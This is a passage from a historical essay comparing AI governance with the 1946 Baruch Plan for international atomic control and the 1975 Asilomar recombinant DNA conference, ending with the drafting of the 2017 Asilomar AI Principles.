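The plans of 1946 would have required countries to give up more independence than the UN Charter did, and no other weapon had prompted anything similar. Zaidi and Dafoe see the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race, and influential people in the United States considered giving up its atomic monopoly. They think such a period requires an extremely disruptive technology and a sense that ordinary international politics has broken down. Both conditions held in 1946. Many people expected the next war to destroy whole cities, the last war had discredited the old diplomacy, and governments were already founding new institutions such as the UN.

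Support for international control was broad but shallow. Byrnes took it up after finding that the bomb gave him no advantage in talks with the Soviet Union. He also wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department. Other officials backed the negotiations so that they could blame the Soviet Union when the talks collapsed. The scientists were more sincere, but in 1946 they spent much of their energy on the domestic campaign for civilian control. Henry Stimson made his case for a deal with the Soviet Union in September 1945, just before he retired as Secretary of War, when it could no longer hurt his career. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of bold policies should look for officials who are about to leave office.

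Violent proposals also became respectable. Several American generals and some newspaper columnists favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher known for his pacifism, argued for threatening war. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where to aim them. If a crisis over AI made governments more open to bold cooperation, it would probably also make them more open to attacking a rival's laboratories.

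Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the failure of international control is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They therefore advise readers to pay less attention to the failure than to how officials formed their beliefs and reacted to new information.

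People have drawn lessons from the failure anyway. In 1972, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* offered the failure as guidance for the next round of missile talks with the Soviet Union. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, takes it as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when everyone would benefit. Signore Galilei's essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (June 2026) suggests that partial, targeted measures may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. Each lesson is plausible, but one failed negotiation is too little evidence to tell which is true in general.

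### Software, companies and the missing shock

In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), the public policy researchers Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argue that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move between countries secretly, but Klyman and Piliero point out that almost nothing can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has released it. Nuclear technology also has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use, since a country can run a power station without making bomb-grade material. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists design a drug might also help a terrorist design a poison.

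The usual reply is that inspectors could track computer chips instead. Both a bomb and a leading AI model require scarce physical inputs, and only a few countries make the most advanced chips. Baker, whose work Hatz reviewed, thinks tracking chips could make an AI treaty about as easy to verify as past nuclear ones if governments develop the methods early. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controlling chips, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. They add that controlling chips helps little once a trained model has leaked.

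Under the 1946 plan, a uranium mine outside the Authority would have been suspicious simply because it existed. Most large data centres serve ordinary customers, so an inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing. The consultants had designed their plan to avoid that sort of question. To avoid it with AI, governments would have to ban all very large computing sites except those of an international body. That would disrupt far more business than the 1946 plan would have, because atomic energy had hardly any commercial use at the time.

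Governments ran all the atomic programmes in 1946, so the United States could offer to hand over Oak Ridge. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable AI models that companies built in 2023 and only two that governments built. A president who wanted to give the leading American AI projects to an international authority would first have to take them from their shareholders. But private ownership may make milder forms of control easier. Governments routinely license and inspect companies, whereas Baruch asked the Soviet government to open its own weapons programme to foreigners.

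Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused nothing comparable, which probably explains why few governments have considered anything as drastic as the Baruch Plan. Even a disaster might not produce an agreement, since the plan collapsed sixteen months after Hiroshima. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is also in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

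Zaidi and Dafoe add a less discussed difference between nuclear weapons and AI. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so it has a natural place to stop. They see no such stopping point for AI. On the other hand, they thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less sharply opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

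### Hatz's defence of the comparison

Hatz accepts most of these differences but thinks critics make too much of them. To find out how researchers use nuclear history, she searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", then followed up their references. Forty-three works remained after she excluded those that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing law to military AI.

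She sorted them by the problem they addressed. Some, like Grace's study of Szilárd, looked at the early years of a dangerous technology. Others dealt with strategy between rival powers. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, modelled a technology race and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. Many of the works on international institutions discussed an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stressed its limits. The rest concerned safety rules within one country. Wasil and colleagues argued that AI developers, like operators of nuclear plants, should have to show that their risks are below a set threshold.

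Hatz's main argument is that a comparison can be useful even if nobody copies the institution. She identifies three functions that do not require close similarity:

- It supplies concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from seeking dominance through superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its computing infrastructure.
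- It offers cautionary lessons. Finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is a lesson too.
- It widens the range of options. Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control from the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, and it is harder to dismiss as a fantasy when American officials once proposed something like it.

Hatz's defence is a good answer to people who object only that software is unlike uranium, because a concept or a warning can carry over between very different technologies. But historians have also questioned whether the usual story is accurate and whose interests shaped it, and the defence is a much weaker answer to those objections.

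She describes nuclear theories of deterrence and stability as well developed and ready to use. But Benjamin Wilson argues that American advisers developed the theory of stability to justify weapons policies they already liked. If he is even partly right, AI researchers who borrow the theory may also adopt a bias towards building more.

The lesson that the Baruch Plan offers for AI depends on why the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues say the Soviet Union rejected it because it would have cemented American dominance, and they infer that a country cannot expect its rivals to accept a plan that locks in its lead in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe think Stalin was unlikely to accept any plan. On their account, fair terms might be necessary but would not have been nearly enough. Hatz adopts the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues draw. She cites Zaidi and Dafoe for other causes of the failure, such as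 Cold War tensions and secrecy, but does not mention their view of Stalin, although that view makes the lesson less useful.

The third function holds up best, because it requires only that serious people proposed international control, though some of them were mainly interested in propaganda.

The way Hatz chose the 43 works also limits what they can show. A search for authors who draw recommendations from nuclear history will mostly find authors who think it offers lessons. The search can show how they use the comparison, but not how often the comparison misleads people. And if a policy that transfers to AI and a policy that doesn't both count as useful findings, it is hard to see what result would count against making the comparison. Hatz does acknowledge that history cannot be rerun to test a lesson, and she asks for humility.

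### Several precedents at once

In *We've Been Here Before*, the historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser complain that people who discuss new technologies too often rely on one episode, usually the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. They compare three histories: nuclear weapons in the 1940s and 1950s, biology and medicine in the 1970s, and a century of forensic technology in American courts. They chose cases that involve harm on different scales, from world security to the health of a neighbourhood to one person's civil rights. Someone who knew only the history of nuclear weapons might think of AI as a matter for governments and militaries, and overlook the defendant whose case depends on software.

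The three histories also offer different remedies. In the nuclear case, officials used secrecy rules against their critics, and the Soviet Union still got the bomb. In medicine, Congress passed a law in 1974 after revelations of abuse, including a study in Alabama that had followed Black men with syphilis for decades. A local board must now review federally funded research on people, and at least one member must represent nonscientific concerns. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts was not enough in any of their cases.

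Klyman and Piliero use other precedents to fill gaps in the nuclear one. The plans of 1946 did not need a way to handle private developers. The Outer Space Treaty suggests one, since it makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space. The Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and required advance notice of them, without weakening either navy. Klyman and Piliero suggest similar notice before a developer trains a very large model. The electrical grid, Martin and Halina's example, would be another candidate for anyone more worried about ownership and access than about weapons.

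A longer list of analogies probably also makes it easier for an advocate to find one that supports the conclusion they want. Klyman and Piliero mention that researchers at Cambridge have collected 55 analogies for AI. It helps to settle on the question first, such as what has persuaded rivals to accept inspectors, and then look at failures as well as successes. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest the naval treaties of the 1920s, the disarmament conference of 1932 and the later treaties on missiles and chemical weapons.

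Guterres lists aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that people already trust. He cannot tell whether accountability earned that trust without also considering cases in which governments held the makers to account but the public stayed suspicious. Nuclear energy may be such a case. Germany regulated its reactors strictly for decades and closed the last of them in 2023 after years of public opposition.

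## The 1975 Asilomar conference and what historians dispute about it

Biologists who defend the Asilomar conference say it won public trust for their field because scientists raised the dangers of their own work before anyone made them. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, in Rice Magazine, reports that Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, finds three competing versions of the story. In the first, the conference is a model of responsible self-government. In the second, it disrupted good research for no reason, and in the third, a scientific elite shut everyone else out. People who tell these versions mostly agree on the outline of events, but they disagree about what the scientists chose not to discuss and whether they acted to protect the public or to keep the government away.

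### One experiment and the 1974 letter

Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford worked with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and can insert its DNA into the chromosomes of a cell it infects. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that he had wanted to use the virus to carry foreign genes into mammalian cells, and that his group had begun by attaching three genes from *E. coli*. Bob Pollack, who worked at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan and telephoned him. Berg recalled in an interview with Discover that he told Pollack to go to hell, then decided he couldn't know that the experiment was completely safe.

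Accounts differ about what Berg gave up. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* says he planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says he had no such plan, and that Pollack worried the genes would get into laboratory cultures of the bacterium. If the second account is right, Berg stopped because of a possible accident and was more cautious than the familiar story suggests.

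Berg also knew that many newcomers to virus research were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemicals and had never learned a microbiologist's safety habits. In January 1973 he held a first, less famous conference at Asilomar on laboratory safety. By that summer Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, a colleague of Berg's at Stanford, had put an engineered plasmid carrying an antibiotic-resistance gene into *E. coli*. A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. After scientists at a summer research conference voted to raise the alarm, its chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences to warn that such engineered molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public", as quoted in Invention and Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*.

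Other laboratories soon asked for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier, and Berg was "really shocked". One laboratory's restraint would achieve little if another could do the same experiment with borrowed materials. In April 1974 Berg's committee met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and decided to ask everyone to stop.

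Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1:** making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. This included plasmids that combined resistances to several useful antibiotics, unless the same combination already existed in nature.
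- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA that can copy itself.

The signatories asked researchers to weigh experiments with animal DNA carefully, because many animal cells contain sequences like those in tumour viruses, but they did not ask anyone to stop. Boyer and Cohen had already joined frog DNA to a plasmid, and work of that kind could continue. Grace writes that the moratorium delayed three types of experiment, apparently counting this warning as a ban.

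The signatories admitted that they were judging potential risks with little experimental data. They wanted the halt to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.

The biologists had no means of enforcing the halt. Many scientists protested, yet Berg, Grace and the National Library of Medicine all report that everyone complied. Leó Szilárd's request for silence in 1939 had failed when one laboratory in Paris refused. The biologists had an easier task, since they asked a small field to give up two types of experiment and the halt lasted only seven months.

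### Four days in February

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, counted 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 journalists. Many accounts give a figure of about 140, which is close to the total of 134 without the journalists. The organisers invited people who did the research or were thinking of doing it, people chosen by the session chairmen, and experts on the hazards. They did not ask governments to send official representatives.

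Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that a few lawyers attended, as did scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric. There were few women, almost everyone was white, and nobody came from China or the Global South. No one attended from the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group. Its members told the participants in an open letter that the public had to take part in such decisions, as Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*.

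*The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* considers how some famous absentees might have changed the conference. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had no practical knowledge of the new techniques and would probably have made little difference. Niels Jerne was on the organising committee but apparently fell ill. He held strong views on the independence of science and might have strengthened the minority who opposed any declaration.

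Alex Capron, one of the lawyers, remembers scientists queuing at a payphone to tell colleagues about the results they had just heard, according to Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). He says the organisers had called the meeting because of the dangers, but the participants were mostly excited about the work.

The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. On the last day participants argued over it section by section and voted by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority wanted most of the research to resume under safeguards. Grace reports that Watson, Cohen and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, voted against the organisers' document. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but soon changed his mind, and at the conference he heckled, saying that nobody could even measure the risks.

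The participants never discussed the draft's fifth section, a proposal meant mainly for American institutions, and Berg and colleagues left it out of the final version. They attached an appendix outlining how someone might monitor compliance. The participants therefore endorsed safety rules without settling who would check that laboratories followed them.

### Containment and the 1976 guidelines

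The final document, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), replaced the halt with a recommendation that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Some containment was physical, such as sealed cabinets and air locks, and the rest was biological, using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Participants worked on designs for these bacteria and plasmids in unscheduled workshops during the conference, and the organisers expected them to make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude".

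| Level of risk | Main precautions | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | no pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets | joining DNA from a frog or an insect to a plasmid |
| Moderate | gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, weakened bacteria | joining DNA from a mammal or an animal virus to a plasmid |
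| High | air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | the more dangerous work with organisms that cause disease |

The statement still deferred a few experiments altogether: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The scale depended on estimates that nobody could yet make well, which Berg and his co-organisers called "difficult and intuitive at first". They also made each investigator responsible for deciding whether an experiment needed more protection than the statement suggested, so the person judging the danger was often the one who wanted to do the experiment.

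In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the scale into detailed rules that assigned each experiment a physical level, from P1 to P4, and a biological level, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The agency funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, so it could punish a university laboratory by withholding money.

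### Berg's account

The standard account comes largely from the organisers. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) wrote that the scientists mainly wanted to protect laboratory staff, the public and the environment. In their account, public debate was rough but produced a consensus for a measured approach. "Restrictive national legislation was avoided," they wrote, and scientists benefited in the long run from their "forthrightness and prudent actions". They thought rules for other hazards should change with the evidence, as the recombinant DNA guidelines had, because regulators often act only after a disaster or keep strict rules long after a risk has turned out to be small.

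Berg was less sure during the argument itself. According to Distillations, Jim Lehrer asked him on PBS in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been the right thing to do in that time and place, but that he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again. He gave his more confident account later, after the fears had faded and the bills in Congress had failed.

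### What the conference left out

Two of the main critical histories are *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), by the Tufts University sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, and *Molecular Politics* (1994), by the historian Susan Wright. Both writers objected that scientists had turned a dispute about who should control genetic engineering, and for what purposes, into a technical question about keeping bacteria inside laboratories. Once people accepted that question, molecular biologists were the obvious experts. The historian Charles Weiner likewise complained that the conference concentrated "on the means, not the ends" (quoted by GMWatch, 2025, a site critical of genetically modified crops).

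Berg and Singer agree that the organisers narrowed the agenda on purpose. They say there was too little time at Asilomar, and that it was premature to discuss engineering plants, animals and people when those uses were speculative and "certainly not imminent".

The most forceful recent version of the objection is *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha. It argues against using Asilomar as a model for gene editing, and points out that the scientists there did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms. Farmers later released such organisms by planting genetically modified crops, which led to decades of boycotts, lawsuits and trade disputes. Jasanoff and her co-authors see these conflicts as the public reopening every subject that Asilomar had closed.

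They overstate two points. They write that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale "did not enter the discussion", but the summary statement recommends stricter containment for large-scale work, sets the ten-litre limit and warns of serious problems to come in industry, medicine and agriculture. They also criticise Berg for praising a settlement that let geneticists "push research to its limits". Those words come from the introductory lines above his *Nature* essay, which an editor probably wrote, since they refer to Berg in the third person.

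One of the programme's five subject areas was the ethical and legal concerns arising from the research, so critics go too far when they say that the conference ignored ethics. However, the organisers did leave out the ethics of using genetic engineering once it worked.

The omission of biological weapons looks worse now than it did in 1975. Most governments had signed a treaty banning them, and the subject seemed closed. But the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for years against such weapons, was not there to press the issue. A discussion probably would not have changed Soviet plans, since the delegates were very unlikely to admit to them.

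### Hurlbut and Parthasarathy on the public's role

Hurlbut himself objects that if scientists decide which dangers are close enough to discuss, they also decide when everyone else may join in. Berg and Singer's defence illustrates this, because they relied on their own forecast to rule out the wider uses of genetic engineering as premature. By the time scientists agree that a use is near, laboratories and investors have usually committed themselves, and the public can only react. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence for a while but has in the end "engendered reactive distrust".

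One difficulty with Hurlbut's argument, as Berg would have recognised, is that somebody has to choose an agenda. A four-day meeting on every possible use of genetic engineering might have settled nothing about the experiments that laboratories were waiting to do. The argument applies better to the years after the conference, when scientists had time to bring in other people and subjects but mostly did so under pressure.

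Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science policy programme at the University of Michigan, thinks the example has done political harm. In a *Science* editorial summarised in the Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), she argued that the conference taught scientists to treat physical risk as the main concern and technical experts as the only proper guides. This left them unprepared when countries in the Global South objected to modified crops on other grounds, such as patents on seeds. She took the argument further that February, in a session about who takes part in discussions of AI. According to the Ford School's *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy* (2025), she said that people feel that science policies affect them deeply but that they have little chance to shape those policies, and that this has caused "a growing crisis of public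 trust".

That is a lot to attribute to one conference. Genetically modified crops and modern insulin both came out of recombinant DNA research and developed under the approach that Parthasarathy criticises. Yet crops met fierce resistance while medicines were much more widely accepted, as *CRISPR Democracy* acknowledges. The narrow agenda of 1975 can't explain that difference by itself. Patients could see what they gained from insulin, whereas shoppers gained very little from a crop that resisted weedkiller.

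The Ford School also describes the participants as 140 life scientists from the United States and Britain, but a third came from outside the United States, including from the Soviet Union. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, find that the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key role in the guidelines on both sides of the ocean. Parthasarathy's point about the Global South still holds, since nobody came from there.

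### Whether the scientists wanted to keep the government out

Fear of outside control influenced the conference. Capron says the lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not take the lead in being careful, people who knew less and had less sympathy for the research would step in. Grace lists the risks of legal liability and future legislation among the factors that seemed to matter. Cobb thinks most participants preferred the status quo and accepted rules only because they expected the federal government to impose harsher ones.

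The evidence about 1974 is less clear. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, treats the moratorium as a way to build trust. It quotes Berg's 2008 essay on scientists who "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". But in their 1995 article, Berg and Singer describe much the same fear as a reaction to the public controversy, so it may not explain why Berg's committee called for the moratorium. The committee also asked a federal agency to write guidelines. Even scientists who wanted no government involvement could safely make that request, because biologists were used to the agency and sat on its committees.

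In slides for a policy meeting, Hurlbut (2019) quotes a blunter remark by David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise the conference. Baltimore said that making rules in a science moving so fast "is probably not a good idea". But he said this in April 2019 about a different technology, after decades in which light regulation had suited biologists very well, so it is poor evidence of what he wanted in 1974.

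Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) offers a reading of the conference that does not require guessing at motives. The philosopher John Austin observed that some statements are actions, such as promises. On this view, the scientists took responsibility by publicly announcing their restraint before anyone else could impose it. Such a promise protects both the people who might get hurt and the independence of those who make it, so the scientists did not have to choose between the two motives.

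### Cambridge and Congress

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The charge was partly fair. The organisers controlled the guest list and asked the Academy to forbid copying or distributing the tapes of the discussions. But the meeting was hardly secret, since 21 journalists attended.

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the public had a say in the matter. Early in 1976 Harvard used a local newspaper's classified advertisements to announce a meeting about a P3 laboratory it planned to build there. The notice mentioned tumours, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard". A secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

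Vellucci held hearings and asked why anyone would put such a laboratory in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. He had grown up fishing in the Charles River and remembered waking to find it full of dead fish. When a Harvard biochemist assured him that the research was safe, Vellucci replied that the university's sewers overflowed into the river. Scheffler argues that this made recombinant DNA a public health matter. Cities had long had the power to stop anything that threatened public health, so Cambridge could ban the research regardless of what the biologists had agreed in California.

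The Cambridge city council halted the research for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders, a former mayor and Krimsky. The board reported in January 1977. Its members said the philosophical issues of genetic engineering were beyond their task, but that decisions about risk should not be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". They let the research go ahead under conditions stricter than the federal ones, and the council made those conditions law. Biologists had feared that laypeople would shut their work down, but the board members, who had time to study the subject, reached conclusions fairly close to the scientists' own.

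Kennedy sponsored a bill in 1977 to put the research under a separate national commission, but withdrew his support that autumn after biologists lobbied hard against it. No federal bill on the research passed. Cambridge's local proposal did become law, although the National Library of Medicine says that no state or local one did, and by 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had their own rules.

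Scheffler disputes an assumption that Berg and his critics both tended to make, that light regulation was good for biologists, whatever it did for everyone else. Biotechnology companies had to find buildings, financing and somewhere to send their waste, and in a town without rules, protests could break out unexpectedly at any stage. Cambridge had already argued the matter out and settled on rules, so companies there knew what they had to do. The region now has the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, but the strict local rules clearly did not drive them away.

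### Patents and companies

Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. According to Cobb, Berg was horrified when he learned of it a few weeks before the conference. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in April 1976, about two months before the federal guidelines appeared. The patent eventually earned Stanford and the University of California roughly $250 million.

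None of this proves that the conference was held for financial reasons. Cohen voted against the statement that allowed the research to resume, and Berg had stopped his own experiment years before anyone thought of a patent. But Boyer and Cohen were among the eleven people who publicly called for certain experiments to be deferred, and their universities stood to profit from the field, which the participants should have known when they voted.

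The guidelines were binding only on federally funded work, so the role of companies also limits what defenders can claim for them. Scheffler estimates that commercial laboratories soon accounted for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA. For most of the technique's history, then, the federal rules applied to most of its users only if they agreed to follow them.

### How much of Berg's account holds up

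The main facts in Berg's account are sound. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that researchers had done millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. According to Grace, Berg also came to see better laboratory safety as one of the conference's most important results.

Grace describes a less orderly episode than the usual account does. Eminent scientists disagreed throughout. Judging the risks required knowledge of infectious disease and epidemiology that most participants probably lacked, and both sides relied heavily on intuition. Grace also examines the critics' concerns that small groups controlled the decisions and that motives other than the public's wellbeing influenced them.

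The good safety record is weak evidence that containment worked. In June 1982 a technician at the company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink in Cambridge. Biogen's president took water samples from nearby sewers, but the company said the bacteria were not dangerous, and nobody has linked the spill to any illness. The spill was one of the accidents people had feared in 1975, and the city was safe because the bacteria were harmless.

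Berg and Singer concede that the scientists who saw no risk at all turned out to be right, which supports those who thought the precautions unnecessary. But those scientists had no better data than anyone else in 1974. The moratorium delayed the field by seven months, which was a modest sacrifice for ruling out a new source of cancer, even if the later paperwork was a much greater burden.

### Returning in 2000 and 2025

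Some of the participants met at Asilomar again in 2000 to look back. Russo wrote in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, 25 years after the conference, that people generally regarded the "contentious and grueling" 1975 meeting as a success. But the participants had come to doubt that it could be repeated. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), the consensus was that the conference had succeeded only because its organisers had limited it to safety, which is the historians' main complaint about it. The same article argues that a group dominated by scientists is too self-interested and unrepresentative to decide whether people should alter their descendants' genes.

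For the fiftieth anniversary, in February 2025, Campos and the Stanford biologist Drew Endy held a meeting that took the opposite approach. About 300 people came from six continents, including activists, artists, social scientists and members of Indigenous groups, and a fifth of them were young researchers. They discussed biological weapons, synthetic cells, AI in biotechnology, the release of engineered organisms and the public's role in all these areas. AI researchers had already held their own meeting at Asilomar in 2017.

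The gathering was far more representative than the first but decided much less. The organisers soon saw that they could not get agreement on even one position for each theme. Participants instead wrote short statements called "entreaties", and the organisers published the 27 that at least a tenth of those present endorsed. Participants writing about whether to use genetic engineering to revive extinct animals simply set out both sides. Human genetic engineering, which the first conference had excluded, hardly came up, although this time nobody had ruled it out.

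Wider invitations did not satisfy every critic either. One participant, who regularly attends United Nations talks on biodiversity, complained in GMWatch (2025) of publicity training and of scientists who said they wanted to move as fast as possible. The participant thought the scientists had missed a chance to regulate themselves more seriously when the US government was unlikely to do so.

Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that gathering the experts made sense in 1975 because so few people did the work that they could more or less control it. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he finds it hard to imagine another such meeting. Cobb, who worries more about money, thinks people have to argue about a technology before large financial interests depend on it, and that for AI it is already too late to do much.

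## The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017, eight years before the biologists' anniversary meeting at Asilomar, the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, company executives, academics and a few campaigners to the same conference grounds, where they agreed on 23 voluntary principles for developing AI. The principles did not halt any research or set any safety levels. Several attendees and signatories have since competed to build the most powerful models, so we can compare what they endorsed with what their companies did.

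### The guests and the site

The institute's founders included Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. At the end of their first conference, in Puerto Rico in 2015, Elon Musk promised money for AI safety research, which came to $10 million. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) explains that the organisers barred journalists from the conference because they wanted to build agreement and thought the press had an incentive to play up divisions.

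The 2017 meeting was the sequel to the 1975 conference and drew about as many people. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the schedule and lists more than 150 attendees. They included Musk, Larry Page of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google's DeepMind laboratory, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI. Guests from outside the industry included economists, philosophers, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and a Human Rights Watch campaigner.

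Two later articles treat the location as a deliberate reference to the biologists' 1975 conference. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* says the organisers picked it on purpose, and Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* calls the choice "no coincidence". Neither quotes an organiser, and the second gets the name of the 2017 meeting wrong. The institute's pages about the conference and the drafting give no reason for choosing the site. Some of those present knew the history, since Grace, who had written the study of the 1975 conference for MIRI, spoke at a workshop just before the main meeting. The echo was probably deliberate, but no statement from the organisers confirms it.

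### From a pile of reports to 23 principles

Lucas Perry of the Future of Life Institute collected opinions from dozens of recent reports on AI by bodies such as the White House and Stanford University. The organisers merged similar opinions into a list of draft principles, sent it to the participants a month before the conference, and rewrote much of it after they replied. At Asilomar, small groups proposed changes, new principles and sometimes several rival versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% supported, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

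The 90% threshold let any group larger than a tenth of those voting block a principle. If about 155 people answered, sixteen could keep a principle off the list, and the companies and laboratories building AI had sent more people than that. Tegmark was sorry to lose a principle against strong assumptions about whether advanced AI would be conscious. It got 88%, roughly three votes short, even after someone replaced "consciousness" with "subjective experience".

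The blogger Scott Alexander, who attended, described most of the draft principles as "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). A Harvard philosopher moderated his table and calmly led it to answers that seemed obviously right in hindsight. He heard that people at other tables nearly came to blows. He thought the conference had convinced everyone that everyone else valued safety research, whether or not they did. The survey results do not rule this out, because people can approve the same sentence while disagreeing about what it means.

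More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of the month, according to CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre on threats to human survival whose staff had helped draft them. The total later reached 5,720. The encyclopaedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* divides this into 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics and 3,923 others, and lists Musk, Hassabis, Sutskever, LeCun and Stephen Hawking among the signatories. Hassabis's signature did not commit Google to anything, and the organisers did not claim that it did. In Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), they said they hoped for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals".

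### The three groups

Principles 1 to 5 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) concern research. Under these principles, researchers should aim for "beneficial" rather than "undirected" intelligence, and people who invest in AI should also fund work on keeping it beneficial. Researchers should also have a healthy exchange with policymakers, foster a culture of cooperation and transparency, and cooperate across teams to avoid cutting corners on safety.

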